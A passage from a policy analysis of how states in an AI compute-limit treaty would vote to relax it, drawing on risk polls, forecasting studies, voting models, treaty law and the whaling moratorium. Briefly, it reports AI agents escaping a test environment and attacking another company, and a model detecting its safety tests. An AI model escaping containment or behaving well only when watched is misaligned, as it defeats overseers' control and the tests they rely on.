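Wording can matter even more when pollsters ask for a probability. In research connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% or one in 15 million, depending on how the organisers phrased the question. Any claim about what the public would tolerate needs to hold when the question is worded differently.

Most of these polls are American. Finke thinks public support for limiting AI is plausible in the United States and the United Kingdom, but notes that data from most countries is sparse. His 33 signatories would therefore start negotiating with little idea of what most of their citizens believe.

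### What have governments said?

Governments' public positions differed sharply at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that people must keep control of AI. French president Emmanuel Macron and Finnish president Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, describes the calls for action as a groundswell.

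These positions are weaker evidence of beliefs about AI risk than they seem. Trump's objection is about who should govern AI, and a president could raise it whether he put the risk at 1% or 30%. He might even reject a treaty because he took the danger seriously and expected China to cheat. A country with no company training models near the proposed limit gives up little by signing a declaration.

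The talks between Washington and Beijing are similarly hard to interpret. In September the two governments discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents, which suggests that both thought serious incidents were possible. It doesn't suggest that they agreed about the risk of extinction, since a government worried only about a cyberattack escalating into war would want the same mechanism. The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions is even weaker evidence of China's beliefs, because the evidence for it comes from an American official's announcement.

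Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of a government's beliefs than speeches. On 12 June, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The government evidently considered the models important enough to disrupt an American company's business. But an order aimed at foreigners fits a fear of misuse, or a wish to stay ahead, better than a fear that nobody can control the models.

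Finke avoids much of this uncertainty by assuming that the signatories would treat AI risk as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and states with similar fears later accepted international inspections. Finke supports the comparison by pointing out that leading figures in AI from both the United States and China have signed a statement to this effect, and argues that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably agree with it. But the people who signed it can't commit their governments. A state could also join for other reasons, such as unemployment or fear of its rival, and would then bring different beliefs to the negotiations over relaxing the limit.

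### Does argument close the gap?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. Few changed their minds. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 was one in a million, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

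The experts were also more likely than the superforecasters to have attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common (42% compared with 9%). Some of the gap in beliefs may therefore reflect whom the organisers recruited.

A smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, followed in 2023 and appeared in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises it. The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by video, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. These are the groups' median forecasts:

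| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants said their changes of mind had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either, since each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming and might eventually do great harm. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements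 reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Otherwise, the concerned participants cared most about evidence of progress in alignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Meeting a relaxation condition based on alignment research would therefore address the concerned group's doubts but give the sceptics little evidence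 they considered important.

The study had 22 participants, whom the organisers selected because they disagreed, so it can't show how easily an ordinary diplomat would change position. A more encouraging finding for negotiators is that, for both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. A government might likewise respond more to its own scientists than to another country's.

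### Will beliefs converge as the risks become apparent?

Finke thinks so, although he expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. So far, the evidence that beliefs are changing is clearer than the evidence that they are converging. AI Impacts' median estimate of extinction or a comparable loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. But researchers were still evenly divided between wanting faster and slower development.

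The Forecasting Research Institute's panel offers a better test because the same people answered the same question nine months apart, in mid-2025 and in April and May 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts grew. The scale measures the size of AI's effects, good or bad, so people who give the same rating could still disagree about the danger.

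In July 2026, after that survey, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test worked and get around it. The attack resembles the demonstrations that the sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement* said would influence them, though a sceptic could still see it as one company's failure to contain its agents.

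Opinion remained divided after the attack. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The poll is small and has no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether the attack changed anyone's mind.

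Even if Finke is right, convergence may help states impose a limit more than it helps them relax one. An attack can make a danger obvious to a government that doubted it. To raise the limit, governments would have to agree that the danger had receded, and good behaviour by AI models is much weaker evidence for that. Rodriguez (2026) describes safety tests in which OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was being tested. A government sceptical of the danger could take a good result as confirmation that the model was safe, while a worried one could suspect that the model behaved well because it knew about the test.

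## How do different beliefs make the terms too lax or too strict?

Suppose the signatories are deciding whether to raise the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The terms are too lax if they allow the increase while the danger remains, and too strict if they prevent it after the danger has passed. The signatories can't tell at the time which mistake they are making, because nobody knows the true risk. A government that puts the risk at 10% may consider the increase reckless, while one that puts it at 0.1% may consider it overdue.

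### What each mistake costs

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most of the harms they expect from advanced AI, including new biological weapons, wars and economic upheaval. The exception is an AI system capable enough to disempower people permanently. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at that level of capability, when people could no longer recover from a failure. Signatories that realized raising the limit was a mistake could lower it to 10²⁴ again, but that would not delete models companies had already trained or stop one that had escaped control.

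Most premature increases in the compute limits might do much less harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and nothing irreversible has followed from it. A mistake might become permanent at some higher level of training compute, but nobody knows where that level is, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would set the limits conservatively.

Waiting too long can also mean that people die who could have been saved. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which is about 62 million a year. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure the diseases that kill most of them, though not all of these deaths would be preventable. He also lists ways a pause could increase the danger. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, lifting the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability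 that is riskier than steady progress. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban through repeated extensions, without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

Terms that are too strict are usually easier to correct than terms that are too lax, since the signatories can raise the limit a year later, but that doesn't help the people who die in the meantime. Strict terms may also fail to keep development restricted. Finke assumes that no signatory can physically halt another's AI development, and warns that a state with too little freedom under the agreement becomes more likely to violate it. That state could then run large training runs secretly, without inspectors.

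### Finke's argument for joint acceptance

Finke argues that the signatories should have to accept the relaxation conditions because this prevents conditions that are too lax or too strict. He makes the argument in a single sentence, which seems to involve these steps:

1. Some signatories believe more strongly in AI risk than others.
2. An organisation that decided alone could choose conditions based on beliefs far from theirs.
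3. If every signatory has to accept the conditions, worried states will reject lax ones and less worried states will reject strict ones.
4. The conditions that all of them accept will therefore be neither too lax nor too strict.

The surveys and forecasts of AI risk support step 1. Step 2 is plausible, and Finke notes elsewhere that the signatory governments as a group might be more or less cautious than an expert council. If they differ, the governments could be the ones misjudging the risk.

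Step 3 is the weak point, because rejecting strict conditions helps a less worried state only if the alternative is less strict. If the limit stays at 10²⁴ until everyone accepts some conditions, a state that rejects strict ones gets no relaxation. It would do better to accept almost any condition that might one day be met. Before the first conditions are in place, Finke's own timetable doesn't keep the limit by default, because the agreement ends if nobody extends it. But this gives the least worried states the stronger bargaining position.

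Finke considers a treaty with no relaxation condition. It could still end under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if all the parties consented, but he notes that it might continue even after the signatories had dealt with the risks.

### An example with five signatories

A simple model shows how much the decision rule matters. Let *b* be the benefit a state expects from raising the limit, *L* the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe, and *p* its estimate of the probability that the increase causes one. The state accepts the increase when *b* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is below *b*/*L*. (This counts the benefit even if there is a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would wipe it out, the threshold becomes *b*/(*b* + *L*), which makes little difference when *b* is small.)

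Suppose five states that signed the agreement estimate the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 8% and 20%. All of them would accept any risk below 2%. Safety research halves each estimate every year. The states vote once a year, and the limit stays where it is until enough of them agree to raise it.

| State's estimate today | When it first accepts | Its estimate by then | Rule under which the limit rises at that point |
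|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Now | 0.1% | Any one state may decide |
| 1% | Now | 1% | Two must agree |
| 3% | Year 1 | 1.5% | Majority |
| 8% | Year 3 | 1% | Four must agree |
| 20% | Year 4 | 1.25% | Unanimity |

The right date for raising the limit depends on the true risk. If that risk is 3% today and also halves every year, a majority raises the limit on time and unanimity raises it three years late. If it is 20% today, a majority raises the limit when the risk is still 10%, five times what any of the states would knowingly accept. Unanimity is too lax only if even the most worried state underestimates the danger. If the true risk is 40% today, for example, it will still be 2.5% when the last state agrees.

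If a body created under the agreement decides instead, the date depends on that body's own estimate of the risk. A body that puts the risk at 1% raises the limit immediately, and one that puts it at 8% raises it in year three. A body that puts it at 40% waits until year five, which is later than any signatory wants.

Requiring the signatories' agreement as well would keep the limit from rising too early, but not from rising too late. The limit would rise only once both the body and the most worried state were satisfied. If the body's estimate is 1%, the increase would move from today to year four. If its estimate is 40%, the increase would still come in year five, unless the signatories could raise the limit without the body's approval.

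If restrictions continue by default, requiring unanimity to relax them guards against terms that are too lax but not against terms that are too strict. If restrictions expired by default, the least worried state could end them by refusing to renew them. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) describes the same trade-off for committees in general. For a committee of a given size, requiring more members to agree makes it approve fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

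The extra delay from requiring unanimity depends on how far apart the states' estimates are and how quickly they fall. If each estimate halved every five years, a majority would agree to raise the limit after about three years, and all the states would agree after about 17. If only the most worried state's estimate fell more slowly, by a tenth each year, unanimity would take 22 years and the majority's date would not change. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the concerned group's final estimate would have to halve more than seven times to reach the sceptical group's. The 20% state's estimate here would have to halve fewer than three times to reach 3%.

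Testing might not bring the estimates together quickly. Bostrom models a safety test that an AI system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. Such a test can identify very dangerous systems but is much less useful for settling smaller disagreements. A system with a 1% risk passes 99% of the time, and one with an 8% risk passes 92% of the time. Shifting the odds between those two risk estimates tenfold would take about 32 passes in a row.

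### How much risk is worth accepting?

The example gives every state the same 2% threshold, but states could disagree even more about *b*/*L* than about *p*. In Bostrom's simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

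These figures count only people now alive and treat every additional year as equally valuable. Jones, an economist, finds that the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In Jones's model, if each doubling of consumption brings the same gain in wellbeing, a 1-in-3 chance of extinction can be worth accepting for very large economic gains. If the value falls off faster, the acceptable risk is much lower. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

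Some people reject this approach. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A government that gives weight to all future generations would set a very low threshold for acceptable risk. With a threshold of 0.001%, the state that puts the risk at 8% would wait 13 years instead of three before agreeing to relax restrictions. With Bostrom's threshold of 97%, even the state that puts the risk at 20% would agree immediately.

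Even governments with the same values could want different dates. Bostrom points out that elderly and seriously ill people have more to gain from an early launch because they are less likely to survive a delay. A country with an older population might therefore accept a risk that a younger country would rather wait to reduce.

The threshold also shouldn't be the only test, because it compares raising the limit now with never raising it, and a state can instead wait another year. Suppose a year's delay loses a tenth of the benefit, or 0.2% of *L*. Since waiting halves the risk, a state should wait as long as half of *p* is more than 0.2%, or until its estimate of *p* falls below 0.4%. If all five states reasoned this way, a majority would agree to raise the limit in year three, and all five would agree in year six. Both dates are later than under the threshold alone, but requiring unanimity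 still adds three years.

### What if the disagreement is random error?

The five states have settled beliefs that differ. They might instead share goals but misread the evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group whose members each estimate the value of an initiative, with some random error, and favour it if their estimate is positive. If any member can go ahead alone, the member with the most optimistic estimate decides. The group then acts too often, a problem called the unilateralist's curse, even though no member is selfish or biased on average.

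The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an initiative. The member with the most pessimistic estimate then decides, so the group acts too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues give as examples UN Security Council vetoes and treaties that every signatory must ratify.

Their model can be used to compare decision rules for a compute limit. Suppose a harmful increase has a value of −1, a beneficial one has a value of +1, and a typical error (one standard deviation) is also 1. Each state then misjudges an increase about 16% of the time. If the states' errors are independent, a group of five gets these results:

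| Who must agree | Harmful increase goes ahead | Beneficial increase fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 58% | 0.01% |
| A majority | 3% | 3% |
| Four states | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five states | 0.01% | 58% |
| One body, as error-prone as a state | 16% | 16% |

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy, because the outcome depends on the median estimate rather than the extremes. In their five-member example, it does almost as well as knowing the true value. A single body avoids the bias towards action or inaction, but no other members can outvote it when it is wrong. It would do slightly better than a majority of five only if its typical error were about half that of a state.

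A majority does best here if the two mistakes are equally bad, but they aren't if a catastrophe is possible. Suppose that each state is still wrong 16% of the time and that harmful and beneficial increases are equally common. Requiring four of the five states to agree is best if approving a harmful increase is between about 5 and 149 times as bad as blocking a beneficial one. Unanimity is best above that range. In the earlier example, the benefit is worth 2% of the loss, so the ratio is about 50 and requiring four states is best.

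When votes are held every year, a blocked increase can come back the following year. Blocking it may therefore delay it by only a year, which strengthens the case for unanimity. Supporters of a harmful increase also need to win only once. If the states made fresh errors each year, the chance of approving the increase at least once in ten annual votes would be 27% under majority rule and 3% if four states had to agree. But governments would probably rely on many of the same researchers and test results, and a stricter rule would give much less protection if they all made the same mistake.

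*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also raises a historical objection to worrying about unilateral action, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether more conformity would have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably opposed doing so. If people who defied the majority have mostly done good, that is an argument against giving each signatory a veto, since a veto makes new initiatives harder. It is a weaker argument for letting one state raise the limit alone, because few of those people risked an irreversible mistake.

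### Why unanimity can be less cautious than it looks

The table assumes that each state votes on its own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show why jurors might not do this when a conviction must be unanimous. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent might therefore reason that the others must have seen signs of guilt, and vote with them. In their model, a unanimity rule can make it likely that juries both convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and larger juries may convict more innocent people.

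States voting on a compute limit could reason in the same way. Suppose each state initially thinks an AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, then secretly tests it with a method that is right 70% of the time. One state gets a bad result. Its vote matters only if all the others vote to raise the limit, which would mean they got good results if they voted on their own evidence. With five states, four good results and one bad one leave a 7% chance that the model is dangerous, which is above the 2% threshold, so the state should still vote against raising the limit. With seven states, six good results and one bad one leave only a 1.4% chance, so it should vote to raise it.

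Every other state with a bad result can reason the same way. If they all disregard their results, the limit rises even though several tests found a problem, and nobody can learn of the problem from the votes. A rule that seems to let any government block a dangerous increase could therefore allow one that several governments had reason to block.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found some of this behaviour in groups of three or six people, who decided under either a majority or a unanimity rule. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions did not fully match the model's predictions.

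Discussion may solve much of the problem. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) challenges the model, and the 1997 working paper shows that jurors can have good reason to vote honestly if they can communicate or if a mistrial is possible. When they vote honestly, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Treaty negotiators are closer to this case because they can share their test results and vote again after a deadlock, but they would still need a reason to be honest with each other. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought.

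Strategic voting also matters most among governments that trust each other's judgement, and less when states know that they have different beliefs. A state that puts the risk at 20% would learn little from a vote to relax restrictions by a state that puts it at 0.1%, because the second state would have voted the same way after almost any test.

Some deference would still help prevent unnecessary vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone about to block an initiative alone should consider how likely they are to be right, given that everyone else disagrees. But a state can't easily tell whether it is the only one with a bad result or one of several that are staying quiet.

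Fear of blame pushes the other way, toward terms that are too strict. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* considers the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new drugs. Their members want safe drugs to reach patients, but a member who votes for a drug that turns out to have severe side effects may suffer personally. A minister or expert voting on whether to raise a compute limit would face a similar imbalance. After a disaster, everyone would know who had voted for the increase, but few people would ever learn about a medicine that keeping the limit longer had delayed.

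### When stated beliefs hide interests

A government might also misstate its beliefs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement. A country that is behind could exaggerate its safety concerns to prolong the limit, while the United States could play down the risk to end it sooner.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that governments often justify vetoes by appealing to the common good, but presume that some vetoes reflect national interests. Their example is from 2011, when the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements on the grounds that it would get in the way of peace talks. A veto over AI would be especially easy to defend, because nobody can prove that a government doesn't believe the risk is 20%.

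How much a state can achieve by lying about its beliefs depends on the decision rule. Suppose the state that puts the risk at 1% is behind and claims to believe it is 40%. Under unanimity, this delays the increase from year four to year five, and the state could delay it indefinitely by repeatedly raising its claimed estimate. Under majority rule, the claim delays the increase from year one to year three, but no exaggeration can delay it further, because three other states are willing to raise the limit by then.

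Unanimity protects better than majority rule against a state that understates the risk. If the state that puts the risk at 3% is ahead and claims to believe it is only 0.1%, a majority raises the limit immediately. Under unanimity, the claim has no effect, because the state that puts the risk at 20% still refuses until year four.

Better safety evidence won't persuade a state acting on its interests. If raising the limit would mainly strengthen its rival, its *b* may be negative, and no estimate of the risk can fall below a negative threshold. The other signatories would have to offer it something else. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to persuade states to join the agreement, and a similar offer might persuade a reluctant state to accept an increase.

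This further weakens Finke's argument, which relies on states rejecting conditions that don't fit their beliefs about risk. If they reject them for other reasons, the conditions that everyone accepts may have little to do with safety. But his timetable offers some protection. States would accept the conditions before knowing who would be ahead when they were met, which makes it harder for states to choose conditions that favour themselves. A state that later tried to block the increase would also have to explain why a standard it had accepted was no longer good enough.

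## What happens when the signatories must agree among themselves?

Both Finke's proposal and MIRI's later draft rely on governments deciding together. How well that works seems to depend on the voting rule and on what happens to the restrictions while governments disagree. Governments have tried several combinations of the two, for whaling, Iraq and Antarctic minerals. Treaty law provides another as the default when drafters don't choose one.

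### If the treaty has no rule for relaxing

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets default rules for treaties that lack their own. China is a party. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American governments have treated much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the convention.

Suppose 33 states have agreed on a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and their treaty has no procedure for raising it. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets them amend the treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, whoever proposes an amendment has to notify every signatory, and each one may take part in the negotiation and the decision. If they hold a conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the new text, unless they choose a different rule. Adoption settles only the wording, and the amendment binds only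 the states that later accept it.

If the other 32 states then raised the limit without Iceland, the original treaty would still govern their relations with Iceland, and each would still owe it compliance with the old limit. A state can charge different trading partners different tariffs, but it can't do a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with respect to some partners and not others. If it does the run at all, it breaks its promise to Iceland. Article 41 lets a smaller group change a treaty among themselves, but unless the treaty provides for this, the change must not affect the other signatories' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. A deal between just the United States and China to train bigger models would probably do both.

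So if the drafters say nothing, the signatories must agree unanimously. Article 54 likewise lets them end the treaty at any time if they all consent. They could also settle the meaning of a vague term later, but again only if they all agree. For example, they might decide that "established consensus" means nine researchers in ten. Article 31 counts such agreements, and the signatories' later practice, towards the treaty's interpretation.

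A single state that thinks the danger has passed has few options. Under Article 56, it can't withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on withdrawal or termination, unless the signatories meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then it has to give a year's notice.

Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, looks more promising. A state may invoke such a change to leave or end a treaty if the signatories did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis for the state's consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Finke thinks a likely case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. Success in safety research would be a much weaker case, because states that limited AI development until it could proceed safely can hardly claim they never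 foresaw that it might become safe. Finke's own example may also fail the foreseeability test, since his published work already describes it.

The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1997, when it ruled on Hungary's attempt to abandon a dam project it had agreed on with Czechoslovakia in 1977. Hungary argued, among other things, that environmental knowledge had advanced since then. The court replied that such advances were not completely unforeseen and a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases. A state that pointed to advances in alignment would probably get the same answer. It would also have to notify the other signatories and normally wait three months before acting. If any of them objected and a year of talks failed, the usual next step would be conciliation, which produces a non-binding report.

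The fallback rules make it quicker and easier for signatories to drop the limit after someone breaks it than after the research succeeds. Under Article 60, if one signatory's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. A huge secret training run would fit that description well.

### The temporary ban on whaling

Whaling is the closest precedent for a ban that governments promised to review. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) aimed to conserve whale stocks to make possible "the orderly development of the whaling industry". It created the International Whaling Commission, where member governments negotiate jointly and have one vote each. A Scientific Committee advises them.

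In 1972, a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling, but the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which then had 14 members, declined to adopt one. Any government can join the IWC by notifying the United States, and many did. California Coastal Commission (2010) describes a global campaign, driven by public outrage, that eventually gathered enough votes. In July 1982, with 37 members present, the IWC voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all catch limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985/86 season. The measure needed three-quarters of the 32 votes cast, or 24, so it passed with one vote to spare.

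Under the review clause in paragraph 10(e) of the *Amendments to the Schedule*, the Commission would follow the best scientific advice, assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest", and consider setting other limits, but it did not have to set any. The paragraph doesn't specify how many whales would be enough or what happens if the review never leads to a decision, so the limit stays at zero if nobody acts.

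A member can opt out of such a decision by objecting within a fixed period. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did, according to the notes to the *Amendments To The Schedule*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened to cut Japanese fishing in American waters. The ban still doesn't bind Norway or Russia.

The International Whaling Commission set no new catch limits for commercial whaling in the review year. Its *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990) moved the dates in the tables forward by a season. The Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) did the same, and explain that new dates were necessary because the meeting had not changed the zero limits. Members who wanted to keep the ban only had to stop the other side from winning a vote on it.

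The scientists, meanwhile, had done roughly what the Commission asked. In 1992, after about eight years of work, the Scientific Committee completed the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches. It allows for wrong population estimates, false reports of past catches and environmental disasters. Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, quotes a leading member of the committee as saying that almost every fishery in the world would have to close if it were held to the same method. The method could still allow catches from abundant stocks, such as some minke whales. Morishita, who later chaired the Commission, argues the whaling countries' case, but he reprints many of the original documents.

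The Commission accepted a draft of the method at its 1992 meeting in Glasgow. The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported that members might lift the moratorium the following April. The Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the finished method in 1993, but the Commission didn't adopt it. The committee's chair, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned on 26 May. In his letter, which Morishita reprints, he wrote that the reasons for not adopting the method "were nothing to do with science" and asked what the point was of having a scientific committee if the Commission treated its unanimous advice "with such contempt".

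The Commission adopted the method in 1994 but wouldn't use it until members had also agreed on a scheme of inspection and enforcement. They held more than 40 meetings on the scheme over more than ten years, but the talks effectively collapsed at Ulsan, South Korea, in 2005. Anti-whaling governments blamed the whalers for resisting international observers and refusing to pay for enforcement. Morishita claims that whenever the whaling side accepted a condition, the other side proposed a new one.

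A year later the whaling side won a resolution, by one vote, declaring the moratorium "no longer necessary". The moratorium stayed in place because the resolution, which needed only a simple majority, wasn't binding. Setting a new catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes. A threshold that high protects whatever rule is already in place. Before 1982, any group with more than a quarter of the votes could keep whaling legal, and since then any such group has been able to keep it banned. Among the 33 states in the AI example, a three-quarters rule would let any nine block an increase in the limit, but also block a reduction after an alarming discovery.

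Members made two more serious attempts at a settlement. A negotiating group spent seven or eight months on a compromise without reaching full consensus, according to the International Whaling Commission's *Proposed Consensus Decision* (2010), so the chair and vice-chair wrote one themselves. Their proposal would have kept the moratorium in the text, but for ten years the Commission would have accepted some whaling and the whaling countries would have caught fewer whales. Members didn't adopt the proposal.

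At the International Whaling Commission's meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018, Japan proposed a committee on sustainable whaling, catch limits for abundant stocks, and a change in the voting rules so that a simple majority could set catch limits in some circumstances. The proposal needed 51 of the 68 votes cast but lost by 41 to 27, with two abstentions. At the same meeting, the Commission adopted a declaration that its purpose is to conserve whales. Japan announced its exit on 26 December and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in July 2019, according to doc.surf's *International Whaling Commission*. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had been killing whales under scientific research permits. Its exit may have saved whales, since the annual quotas in its research programmes came to about 640 and its commercial quota for 2020 was 383.

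An AI agreement couldn't count on such a mild ending. If China or the United States left after losing a vote, it wouldn't limit itself to a few training runs, and the other country would have little reason to stay.

### Was the disagreement about risk or about values?

If governments had disagreed only about whether whaling would endanger whale stocks, the Scientific Committee's method should have brought them closer. Some did describe the disagreement that way. Morishita quotes the American commissioner, who in 1974 asked for a ten-year moratorium because fin whale catches were falling and the data were poor. In 1979 Sweden wanted a moratorium because of gaps in the science, and was prepared to discuss whaling again once there were results. Spain called the 1982 decision "a temporary interruption".

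Britain's position was more complicated because it was concerned about cruelty as well as stocks. It told the Commission in 1979 that whaling should resume only if stocks recovered and methods of killing improved. Two years later it wanted proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that hunting was safe for the stocks, along with satisfactory methods of killing. Counting whales could not resolve the concern about cruelty. Britain had stated this condition before the vote, but nobody wrote it into paragraph 10(e), so the scientists spent eight years addressing only the condition about stocks.

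In 1994 the Commission went further and banned commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales. Governments that voted for that wording weren't waiting for better population estimates. The 1982 majority seems to have included, from the start, both governments that wanted a temporary pause and governments that wanted a permanent ban, and the wording let both vote for it. During the 1982 debate, the Seychelles and St Lucia assured other delegates that the proposal was about catch limits and wasn't a ban. This explanation seems likelier than Morishita's conclusion that campaigners turned a routine conservation measure into a moral prohibition.

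There were also real doubts about risk. As Morishita accepts, calculating a safe catch is useless if whalers exceed it. In the 1990s, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed nearly 180,000 whales without reporting them. A government could insist on strict inspection without any moral objection to whaling. It could also insist because it knew the other side would refuse, and outsiders could not tell the two motives apart.

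The ban later became a reason to treat the whales as endangered. In 1997 and 2000, Japan asked the members of the convention on trade in endangered species to move Antarctic minke whales out of its strictest category. The convention's secretariat found that the whales didn't meet the biological criteria for that category, but in 2000 it recommended rejecting the request because the Commission was maintaining the moratorium. Similarly, if a compute limit stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP for ten years, people might take it as proof that larger models are dangerous, though it would only show that the signatories hadn't agreed to raise it.

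An AI agreement would probably bring together "not yet" and "never" states too. Some people want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe. Others, like the American lawmakers who want a permanent ban on superintelligence, object to building it at all. A vague promise to review the restrictions would make it easier for both groups to sign, but a few years later they would discover that they had understood the promise differently. Even if alignment research succeeded completely, the "never" states might still vote against relaxing the restrictions.

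The treaty could reduce the problem by setting safety tests for raising the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, while keeping the creation of superintelligence banned until the signatories adopt a separate amendment. A "never" state could then accept a modest increase without giving way on superintelligence, the issue it cares about most. It might still refuse, for fear that the first increase would make the next one easier. Before any government signs, negotiators should ask it what test result would persuade it to vote for an increase, because a government that can't name one probably belongs in the "never" group.

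### Iraq and the reverse veto

A substantive decision by the UN Security Council needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. The veto usually blocks new action, but after the Gulf War it prevented the Council from ending measures already in force.

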